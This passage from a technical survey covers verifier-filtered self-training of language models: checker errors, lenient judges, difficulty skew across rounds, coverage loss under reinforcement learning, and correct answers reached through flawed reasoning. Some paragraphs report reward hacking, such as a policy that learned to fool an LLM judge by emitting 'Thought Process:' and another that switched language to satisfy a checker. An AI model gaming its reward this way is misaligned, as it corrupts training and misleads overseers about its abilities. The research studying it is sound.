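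How many problems disappear depends on how the rejections are spread across them. If every correct expression has the same independent 20% chance of rejection, coverage of the expression problems falls only from 99.6% to 98.3%. But if the checker rejects every attempt at 20 of the problems because it can't parse the answers, coverage drops to 80%, though the share is still 44%. Capping the number of attempts kept per problem would largely correct the first pattern but wouldn't help with the second, because those 20 problems have no accepted attempts to keep.

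Real checkers' failures seem to be partly correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, where 0 would mean the failures are independent and 1 would mean the checker fails on all eight attempts or none. Gupta and Joshi caution that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

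Training can also adapt the policy to what the checker accepts. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), described in the survey, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Rejections then become rarer, but only because the model has changed how it writes.

Correcting false rejections adds fairly little training time. *TinyV* adds a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines only the answers the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy after reinforcement learning by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The *TinyV* experiments do not establish how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

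### Rewarding tasks that rules cannot score

Developers can go further and let a language model judge everything. In the simplest setup, the judge checks whether the attempt agrees with a reference answer, so answers can be a sentence or a paragraph long. But judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker in the table accepted no wrong answers, while the language model accepted 33.6% of them. If 30% of attempts had correct answers, the rules would keep 27% of all attempts, all with correct answers. The model would keep 49%, and nearly half of those would have wrong answers.

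So a lenient judge can reverse the original skew. In a mixed dataset, the tasks it scores would gain weight over rule-checked tasks with the same success rate, and much of the added weight would come from incorrect samples. A policy in reinforcement learning can also learn what a judge rewards. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that could be fooled by phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

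A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts. For a medical question, it might list criteria such as "recommends urgent care" and "asks about current medication". A judging model marks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total. This makes it possible to train a model on open-ended advice, but both the judging model and the list of criteria can be wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that a response had failed and wrongly denied 6.8% of those it had met. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge removed that trend. Even so, other judges who did not see the rubric preferred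 the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric must have missed much of what made an answer good.

Rubrics also depend on someone already having a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

*RLPR* (2025) replaces the judge with a reward for reasoning that raises the policy's own probability of the reference answer. On general questions with human labels, this score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based checker and 61% for rules. The method still needs a reference answer, and rewards of this kind undervalue correct paraphrases.

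Formal proof is the most reliable option once a problem has a formal statement, but Lean certifies only that statement, which may not express the intended problem. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, but dropped one after learning that its formal version was wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) audited five formal benchmarks and recorded 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Trivially true statements add worthless proofs to the kept set, and unprovable ones cause problems to drop out unnoticed. Formal proof also cannot check tasks like giving advice or writing essays.

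### Whether the skew shows in what models can do

If training favours checkable tasks, models should be strongest on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long human testers took. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

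In one judgement task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Selection by checkability would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence about the cause because METR tested finished models and did not vary their training data. Designing a useful evaluation may be harder than completing a long programming task, and there is no common scale for comparing their difficulty. Developers' priorities could also explain the pattern. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the measures on which progress has sped up come mainly from programming and mathematics. Correctness is easy to check in these areas, but developers also deliberately set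 out to improve models' performance in them.

Attempts to separate such causes have made little progress. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's Time Horizon* looked for properties of tasks that would explain where models do well and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, mostly because of limits in the data and the method. AI agents did better on one set of tasks, MirrorCode, than on another, and the paper cites METR's guess that this was because the MirrorCode tasks have precise, checkable specifications "and/or" companies already train on similar ones.

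Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that models can be worse at a kind of task without improving slowly at it. He estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On a set of conceptual arguments that experts had scored, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

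His examples are evidence that models can improve at tasks without an exact check. They don't show that training only on checkable tasks improves performance on the others, since developers may also train on judged or rubric-scored work. Also, once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs, so the benchmark makes part of the task checkable.

The only controlled evidence is on a much smaller scale. Egashira and colleagues introduced checker errors into synthetic reasoning tasks, so they knew exactly what the checker rejected. When the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain, the policy's true accuracy stopped improving.

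## How large the skew is and what repeated training does to it

An audit of a kept set compares it with the problems that developers put into the search. The audit needs the full list, including problems with no accepted attempt, because the kept set alone doesn't show what the filter removed.

### What to measure

The basic way to measure the skew is to sort the original problems into difficulty bands and divide each band's share of the kept set by its share of the original problems. A ratio of 1 means the filter left the band's weight unchanged. In the earlier example with three equal bands, the ratio is 2.2 for the easy band and 0.025 for the hard band.

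Coverage within each band shows why a score is low. A band can lose weight because the policy never solved most of its problems, or because it solved them only once or twice each. Reweighting the existing solutions corrects only the second cause.

Solution length is a less direct sign and needs to be compared within each band, because a drop in the overall average can mean either that hard problems have disappeared or that the policy now writes shorter solutions to the same problems.

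Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a solution *y* of *T* tokens (words or word pieces) to a problem *x*, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the kept set has fewer high-perplexity solutions than a human-written set for the same problems, unusual solutions are missing.

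Unusual solutions are not always useful for training, however. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used the second version of BFS-Prover to measure the perplexity of Lean proofs. The average was 2.61 for proofs from expert iteration, 2.88 for proofs from a real analysis textbook and 3.20 for proofs from a convex analysis textbook. Fine-tuning on the textbook proofs made the prover worse at a new set of optimisation problems, and removing the most surprising proofs reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the style of the textbook proofs, whose steps were valid but steered the search into branches that made no progress.

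### Failure rate as a measure of difficulty

Difficulty bands can come from human labels, such as the five levels of MATH. Many datasets have no such labels, so Tong and colleagues estimate difficulty from the *failure rate*, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are wrong. The correct attempts can then be reused as training data, which saves computation. An audit should use a separate batch of attempts to define the bands, because if the same attempts also supply the kept solutions, every problem with a failure rate of 100% has no kept solution by definition.

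Small batches of attempts also put some problems in the wrong difficulty band. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, so a band of "never solved" problems contains many that are only moderately hard. It also contains problems with wrong reference answers, which no sound attempt can match.

The main weakness of failure rate is that it depends on the model as well as the problem. In *SHARP* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning had a much higher pass rate than an ordinary model of the same size on the same problems. This matters most over repeated rounds, because problems move out of the hard band as the policy improves, so a shrinking hard band can be a sign of progress. Fixing the bands before the first round avoids this confusion. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reduces the dependence on any one model by averaging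 failure rates over five models for each of 607 problems, though the result still depends on which five are used.

### Three audits

Tong and colleagues audited part of MetaMathQA, a popular collection of synthetic solutions. That part contains the correct answers from GPT-3.5's repeated attempts at the MATH training problems. It had no new solution for 51.1% of the problems in Level 5, the hardest level, and only 10.5% of its samples came from that level. Level 5 is the largest of the five levels in the original problem set, so it holds at least a fifth of the problems, and its share of the samples was at most about half its original share. The skew was milder on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough for a model to solve in a few attempts.

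Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found a larger skew in a vision-language model (LVLM), which takes images as well as text. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on its own solutions to mathematics problems with pictures. The problems were spread evenly over five difficulty levels, but with 16 attempts per problem, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the kept solutions and the hardest 1.5%, a ratio of 34 to 1.

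In one of their experiments, they repeated kept solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often, and the two shares became 24.8% and 6.6%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The remaining gap mostly reflects hard problems that the model never solved, so most of the original imbalance came from unequal numbers of solutions per problem. This split is approximate, because the repetition also changed the models that produced the later samples.

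A dataset can consist mostly of easy problems even when a strong model writes the solutions. For *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning problems with images, had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model solve them, and discarded solutions that disagreed with the reference answer. They then gave a 4-billion-parameter model four attempts at each of the 1.77 million remaining problems. It solved about 67% of them on every attempt, 26% on some attempts and 7% on none. Fine-tuning on only the problems it never solved worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on all of them.

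These figures cover only the problems that passed the filter, so we can't tell from them how much of the imbalance the filter caused. Some of the source datasets were already easy, especially the multiple-choice science questions from school textbooks. Self-training on the small model's own solutions from those four attempts would have missed all 123,000 problems in the most useful part of the dataset.

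### What happens over several rounds

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, tracked repeated self-training in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. In every later round, the latest model made *k* attempts at each problem, and they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the correct attempts. They ran the whole process for several values of *k*.

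With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models became worse than they were after the first round. A simple explanation is that the sampled data covered fewer problems than the human-written set, which has a solution to every problem. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.3, a single attempt leaves that problem out of the data 70% of the time. With more attempts, accuracy rose at first but stopped improving after the third round.

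To test whether the missing problems were responsible, Ding and colleagues added the human-written solution for every problem the model had failed to solve. This improved accuracy for every model and every *k*, reducing the losses at one or two attempts and raising the plateau somewhat at higher *k*. These results led them to develop a method that gives the model hints on unsolved problems.

The test supports their explanation, but the additions both restored missing problems and put human writing back into the training data. Adding the same number of human-written solutions to problems the model had already solved would separate the two effects. Some of the plateau may also have other causes, because it appeared on GSM8K, where the skew is fairly mild, while Ding and colleagues measured the loss of difficult problems on MATH.

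Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern over five rounds. Training on 16 attempts per problem rather than 4 gave accuracy that was 3.89 points higher after one round but 0.39 points lower after five. Problems that the model solved every time took up a growing share of the kept set. They call this a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. Part of this growth would occur with any improving model, because it learns to solve more problems reliably.

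The change in solution length is harder to explain as progress. Solutions to problems at the hardest level shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, while those at the easiest level stayed about the same length. By the fifth round, the hardest problems had the shortest solutions. The model had probably begun to skip reasoning on problems it could not work through, in which case some accepted answers would be lucky guesses.

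Once training has stalled, more sampling may find almost nothing. After its training plateaued, the model in *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) solved none of 197 hard problems with 64 attempts at each, and one with 128 attempts at each.

### A proof that training favours likely paths

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* that this kind of narrowing occurs in a simplified model of reasoning. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

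The paper models a solution as a path through *L* layers of states, from a question to an answer. The next step depends only on the current state, so the process is a Markov chain. From each state, up to *M* next steps are likely, each with a probability of around 1/*M*. Every other step has a probability far below 1/*M*² or is impossible. A path is *easy to reason* if all its steps are likely and *hard to reason* if at least one is unlikely. The paper's abstract appears to swap the two, pairing easy steps with low probability, but its definitions and proofs use the terms this way.

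Several problems can start from the same state, and a path that solves one may fail on another. Comparing digits from left to right shows that 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but it doesn't work for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, where the model has to calculate the sums. Bu and colleagues assume that the share of problems a path solves is proportional to the path's probability under the pretrained model.

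The analysis covers four training methods without the common penalty for moving away from the original model: RAFT, GRPO, REINFORCE and PPO. With exact gradients and enough training, all four push the probability of every hard-to-reason path for the trained task below any chosen threshold ε. A problem that only such paths can solve then has a success rate of at most ε. If developers add the penalty or discard attempts that are already very likely, hard paths keep some of their probability.

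A shorter calculation shows why the gap grows. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the initial probability of path *y* and *R*(*y*) the share of problems it solves, and suppose that each round fits the model exactly to its accepted attempts. Then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,R(y),\qquad R(y)\propto\pi_0(y),$$

and after *t* rounds $\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{t+1}$. In the example that Bu and colleagues simulate, the easy path starts out 5.5 times as likely as the most likely hard path. By this calculation, it would be 30 times as likely after one round and 166 times after two.

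The result depends on the assumption about *R*. If two paths solve the same problems, *R* is equal for both and the filter leaves their ratio unchanged. Narrowing occurs in this calculation because common approaches also work on more problems, so they pass the filter more often.

In the simulation, which uses gradual training, RAFT raised the proportion of easy valid paths from 22% to 95% and cut that of hard valid paths from 8.1% to 2.3%. Most of the gain came from removing invalid paths, so average accuracy rose steeply even as the hard paths became rarer. The proportion of valid paths for a second task that was not part of the training fell from 21% to 3%.

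The theorem shows where training ends up, but not how fast. The number of training steps in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and Bu and colleagues caution against applying the result directly to large models. Their formula for RAFT also lets the samples change with the model during an update. Real pipelines train on stored attempts. The first update on these attempts is the same as in REINFORCE, so the REINFORCE result is more relevant to real pipelines.

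### Reinforcement learning and shrinking coverage

Researchers use *pass@k*, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, to look for this narrowing in real models. Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. Average accuracy increases from 26% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts drops from 99% to 23%.

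Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, observed this pattern when they trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose for every model on all four benchmarks. They tracked pass@256 during training for one of the models, and it fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in many attempts, before and after training. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Minerva is a set of quantitative science problems.

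| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.9 → 67.8 | 67.8 → 64.1 | 95.6 → 95.0 | 70.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.8 → 84.8 | 67.6 → 58.6 | 96.0 → 92.8 | 66.9 → 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.7 → 49.3 | 48.2 → 25.3 | 91.4 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |

Coverage fell in ten of the twelve comparisons and rose slightly in two. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so some of the differences there amount to one or two problems.

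Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss to the way an update on one problem affects others. After a small update on attempt *y* at problem *x*, the log-probability of a solution *y*′ to another problem *x*′ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),\ \nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big\rangle.$$

Here η is the learning rate, *A* measures how much better the attempt scored than expected, and the angle brackets measure how strongly training on the two solutions moves the model's parameters in the same direction. If it moves them in opposite directions, reinforcing a correct solution to one problem makes the correct solution to the other less likely. On hard problems, the model rarely produces a correct attempt that could reverse this effect.

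The Qwen model could answer in ordinary language or by writing code. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so training gradually eliminated code. But code had worked better on Minerva, and coverage there fell.

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on MATH and gave them 64 attempts at each test problem. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, stayed flat. The largest gains on the training problems, about 45 points, were on those the model had solved around 40% of the time. This is expected, since GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. Among the training problems that Qin and colleagues examined, the model learned to solve only two that it had never solved before, and it solved no new test problems. They call this a "coverage wall".

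Qin and colleagues may have seen no loss of coverage because of how they sampled. Training made their models less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, so they compared each model at the temperature where it solved the most problems. A comparison at a single temperature can make a trained model's coverage look worse than it is. The length of training may also matter, since coverage kept falling throughout Nguyen and colleagues' runs.

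A coverage wall is compatible with the large gain on hard problems that Chaudhry found with GRPO. The base model already solved those problems some of the time, so training could make it solve them more reliably without enabling it to solve any problems it had never solved before.

### Evidence that rounds can reach harder problems

Expert iteration in formal mathematics has sometimes increased the number of theorems a model can prove. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran it on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. In each round, the model searched once for a proof of every theorem. Polu and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on the steps from all the proofs found so far, with duplicates removed. The model proved 17,390 theorems (67.8%) in the first round and 19,476 (76.0%) in the ninth.

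Over the same rounds, the average proof shortened from 4.8 steps to 4.0. This resembles the shrinking solutions that Guo and colleagues found, but the search prioritized goals that seemed to have short proofs, so the model could find shorter proofs of familiar theorems while also proving new ones.

Polu and colleagues suspected that each round proved slightly harder theorems, which then supplied better training data for the next. To test this, they generated 5,600 inequalities by combining known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to depths of zero to six. They gave the model proofs of 100 separate easy examples, but no proofs of these inequalities. Over the rounds, the model proved only six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth, while a comparison run that kept searching without retraining proved none.

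Coverage also grew on theorems outside the training set. With 64 searches per theorem, the share the model proved rose from 72.0% to 75.8% on mathlib's validation set and from 41.2% to 44.1% on miniF2F's. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for GRPO.

The increase in BFS-Prover's average proof length, from 10.2 steps to 16.7, is weaker evidence because Xin and colleagues removed easy and newly proved theorems from the pool in every round. Later averages therefore come from theorems left unproved in earlier rounds.

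Removing proved theorems from the pool can by itself produce a rise of this size. Suppose a pool has 900 theorems with 8-step proofs and 100 with 20-step proofs. In each round, a model that never learns proves two thirds of the remaining short ones and a quarter of the remaining long ones. The proofs it finds average 8.5 steps in the first round and 16.5 in the sixth.

BFS-Prover's results on miniF2F show that it learned, but the proof lengths can't measure how much. Xin and colleagues also report that individual steps kept a wide range of lengths and that very short steps became slightly less common. This suggests that the model had not narrowed to a few kinds of step, although the changing pool may have contributed to this pattern too.

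### What separates the two outcomes

The studies of repeated rounds differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Study | Data used in each round | Treatment of easy or repeated solutions | Human-written data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Latest round only | All correct attempts kept | First round only | Plateau after round three |
| Guo and colleagues | Latest round only | All correct attempts kept | None | Plateau, then some decline |
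| Polu and colleagues | All rounds | Duplicate steps removed | Every round | More theorems proved up to round nine |
| Xin and colleagues | All rounds | Easy proofs left out, proved theorems removed | Initial data, with more added later | Longer proofs in later rounds |

The two studies in the lower half also used Lean, which rejects invalid steps, so the table can't show which difference matters most. But some of the differences have been tested separately.

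Keeping data from all rounds seems to help. With a second vision-language model, InternVL2.5-4B, Guo and colleagues pooled eight attempts per problem from each of five rounds and trained on the correct ones. Average accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 48.3% after five rounds that each trained only on the latest attempts. Drawing all 40 attempts from the original model gave 48.1%, so the improved models must have contributed solutions that the original rarely found.

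Giving each solved problem equal weight also raised final accuracy by 0.9 to 2.3 points in Guo and colleagues' four main comparisons. This result supports removing duplicates and limiting easy solutions, as both Lean systems did in different ways.

Studies differ more in how much they search per problem than their numbers of attempts suggest. Polu and colleagues made only one attempt per theorem in each round on mathlib, but that attempt could expand 512 states and propose eight steps from each. A single sampled solution, as in Ding and colleagues' weakest setting, explores far less. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) derives a guaranteed minimum for the next model's performance that rises with both the number of problems and the number of attempts at each.

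Even a large search needs problems just beyond the policy's current reach. When Polu and colleagues added 327 competition-style exercises that they had formalised by hand, the model proved only 100, and they suspected that the gaps in difficulty were too wide. The policy must also be able to apply what it learns on one problem to others. In an artificial task where a model navigates a tree of solution steps, Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning got past the coverage wall when the model could try new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure.

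## Right answers with wrong reasoning or wrong labels

A filter also keeps some attempts that should have failed. Three faults cause this. In the earlier problem, *a* + *b* = 5 and *ab* = 7, so the sum of the squares is 11.

- Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. An attempt works out 2*ab* as 12 instead of 14, then subtracts 12 from 25 and writes 11, so the two errors cancel.
- The reference answer can be wrong. If somebody subtracted *ab* only once and stored 18, the checker rejects every sound attempt and accepts the ones that repeat the mistake.
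- The checker can accept a wrong answer. An attempt that ends with "11 or 18" passes a program that only looks for the reference answer somewhere in the last line.

All three produce false positives, but they respond differently to difficulty and to further training.

### How the wrong share grows with difficulty

Suppose the reference answer is correct and the checker accepts every attempt that ends in it. Let *g* be the probability that an unsound attempt still ends in the reference answer. Besides the *kp* sound attempts, the filter then keeps an average of *k*(1 − *p*)*g* unsound ones, so the contaminated share of the accepted attempts is

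$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p+(1-p)\,g}.$$

The number of attempts cancels out, so more sampling doesn't change the share. With *g* = 0.02 and eight attempts at each problem, the three bands of 100 problems look like this:

| Success rate | Sound attempts kept | Unsound attempts kept | Contaminated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 720 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 240 | 11.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 15.8 | 66% |

The share exceeds one half when the success rate falls below roughly *g*. Across the whole kept set it is only 2.9%, because most of the attempts are on easy problems. A spot check of 100 random examples would include two or three from the hard band and could easily miss the problem.

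False positives also inflate coverage. The filter keeps at least one attempt for about 21% of the hard problems, but the policy has solved only 8% of them with sound reasoning.

The value of *g* depends on the kind of answer. Blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a question with four options, and at that rate 37% of the accepted attempts in the middle band would be contaminated. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess succeeds 0.1% of the time. For a proof in Lean, *g* is zero with respect to the formal statement. But language models rarely guess blindly, so estimating *g* requires reading their attempts.

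### What readers of the reasoning find

In 2022, researchers read a 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 MATH problems, twenty from each difficulty level. Among the answers that matched the reference, the reasoning was wrong or incomplete in an average of 8%, with under 5% at Level 1 and 30% at Level 5, though the Level 5 figure is based on at most six answers. For problems where only one of 256 attempts matched the reference and the most common answer was wrong, the researchers estimated that 30% of the single matches were false positives.

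The second estimate gives a rough value for *g*. One match in 256 attempts is an acceptance rate of 0.4%, and 30% of that is about 0.1%. With *g* = 0.001, the contaminated share of the hard band would be 9% instead of 66%.

Wang and colleagues had human annotators check solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step for false positives, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They compared repeated sampling with two kinds of tree search, including Monte Carlo tree search. With both approaches, accuracy was higher when judged by final answers than when judged by the annotators, however many samples the model drew. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the false positive rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Specialised training mattered more than size on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower false positive rate than the general-purpose Llama with 70 billion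 parameters.

Wang and colleagues also found many more false positives when they counted a problem as solved if any sample matched the reference answer than when a reward model picked one solution. A training filter that keeps every matching sample works like the first method.

Their examples show how solutions with wrong reasoning can pass the check. One problem asked for the second term of a continued fraction for the cube root of 2, which is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated this sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but both round down to 3. Another problem asked for the largest possible |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when |*ax*² + *bx* + *c*| is at most 1 for *x* between 0 and 1. The model assumed convenient values at three points, found a polynomial that gives 17, and checked that it met the condition, but never showed that no other polynomial gives a larger value. In a third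 solution, the model listed seven steps without carrying out any of them and then gave the correct answer, 245, which it had probably memorised.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about the second example, because finding the best candidate is useful work even without a proof. False positive rates therefore depend on how strict the annotators are.

### Rates from judging models

Checking reasoning by hand is slow, so most of the recent estimates come from language models. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check correct answers from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to evaluate 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flaws in 26% of the correct responses.

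These rates may be too high, because Ding and colleagues found that many judging models flag trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified. If 10% of accepted solutions are flawed, and a judge flags 90% of those and 15% of the sound ones, the measured rate would be 22.5%. Judges can also miss flaws. Wang and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, on 453 human-labelled solutions, and none reliably detected correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

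Even so, luck can't explain rates this high on problems with numerical answers. Suppose half of the attempts at a problem match the reference and 30% of those matches are unsound. Then 35% of all attempts are sound and 65% are unsound, including 15% that match the reference, so *g* is 15/65, or 23%. Most of these unsound matches must contain a slip or gap that doesn't affect the result, or come from a model that can reach the answer without the reasoning it writes down.

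Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability is settled at the start, the reasoning has little influence on the answer. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, the reasoning is complete enough to be understood without the question.

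In one study, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards only for the final answer. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell for 19 of them, and its completeness fell for 17. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The models were small and the puzzles synthetic, but the results show that rewarding answers can improve accuracy without improving the reasoning.

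### Why more training does not remove the flaws

The contaminated share can stay the same while accuracy rises. Suppose fine-tuning fits the model exactly to its accepted attempts at one hard problem, where *p* is 0.01 and *g* is 0.02. Before training, 1% of attempts are sound, 2% are unsound but reach the right answer, and 97% fail. After training, every attempt reaches the right answer, but only 34% are sound. Accuracy by final answer has risen from 3% to 100%, while the unsound share of correct answers is still 66%. A second round changes nothing, because the checker already accepts every attempt.

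Real models learn general habits as well as particular solutions. Two arithmetic errors that happened to cancel are unlikely to recur, so training should gradually remove such flaws. But a habit of skipping steps or assuming convenient values can recur every time.

The *FAPO* experiments fit this account. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of its correct answers stayed near 30%. When they grouped problems by the model's accuracy, that share was highest on the problems with the lowest accuracy, as the formula predicts.

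A judge that wrongly flags a fixed fraction of sound solutions would also produce a nearly constant rate. But treating the flagged attempts as failures during training raised the final accuracy on AIME 2024, so many of the flags were probably right. The improvement was slow at first. Ding and colleagues suggest that flawed solutions help a weak model find correct answers early on but hold it back later.

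### When tests accept wrong programs

In programming, the checker is often the weak point, because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined patches that a model wrote for SWE-Gym, a collection of real software repair tasks. In a random sample of 300 patches that passed the tests, 87 (29%) were false positives. Judges from two families agreed that another 97 were correct, and the other 116 were undetermined. The true share of false positives is therefore between 29% and 68%.

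Stricter tests caught some of these errors. They rejected 18.9% of the patches that had passed before on the tasks where they were added, and both families judged 96.1% of the rejected patches to be incorrect.

### When the reference answer is wrong

If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution. A policy that always solves the problem correctly then has a measured success rate of zero, so the problem looks as hard as possible. Any attempt that passes has reached the wrong answer, so 100% of the passing attempts are contaminated, whatever the true success rate.

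Problems with wrong reference answers are concentrated among those the policy never solves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers that the policy never produces, and another 50 are so hard that all attempts fail. The "never solved" group then contains 80 problems, and 38% of them are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the whole set.

In the SWE-Gym results, faulty tests are concentrated in the same way as faulty answers. Tasks with tests that reject correct patches accounted for 20% of the groups of attempts with mixed results, but 69% of the groups in which every attempt failed. On 29 such tasks, removing the faulty conditions let 31% of the failed patches pass. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since the remaining tests can also be too weak.

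Pipelines differ in how they handle problems the policy never solves. *T1* (2025) sampled 16 responses per problem and kept only those with a pass rate above zero and below 30%, partly to remove problems with wrong labels. This filter also removes hard problems with correct labels, and it keeps some mislabelled problems, because the model sometimes produces the wrong answer given as the label. If the model produces that answer 5% of the time, the problem has a 56% chance of passing the filter.

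*ReDiPPO* (2026) did the reverse, discarding problems for which all eight sampled responses were correct and keeping those for which none were. This preserves the hard problems but also raises the share of mislabelled ones, because almost all the discarded problems have correct labels.

Estimates of label error rates vary widely between datasets. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction and a second verified it. An earlier, independent correction of a BIRD test set changed 32% of 498 examples. Zhu and Kang chose BIRD because audits had found many errors in it, so these rates are probably well above average. Queries are also easier to get wrong than numerical answers,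 because an ordinary question can be ambiguous and the right query depends on what the database contains.

### How much error training tolerates

Developers can measure the effect of wrong labels by adding them deliberately. The published experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, where the checker compares new attempts with the altered labels throughout training.

| Experiment | Wrong labels | Result |
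|---|---|---|
| *One Training Example*, mathematics | 60%, correct answers altered at random | Training still worked well |
| *One Training Example*, mathematics | 90%, altered in the same way | Worse than training on one correctly labelled problem |
| Rahman and colleagues, mathematics, science and graph puzzles | Up to 30%, the model's own most frequent wrong answer | Close to clean labels in most settings |
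| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen on mathematics and science | Up to 70%, same kind | Still improved on the starting model |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama on mathematics and science, Qwen on graph puzzles | 50% or more, same kind | Clear losses |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 10%, a model's wrong answers | 1.5 points below clean labels |
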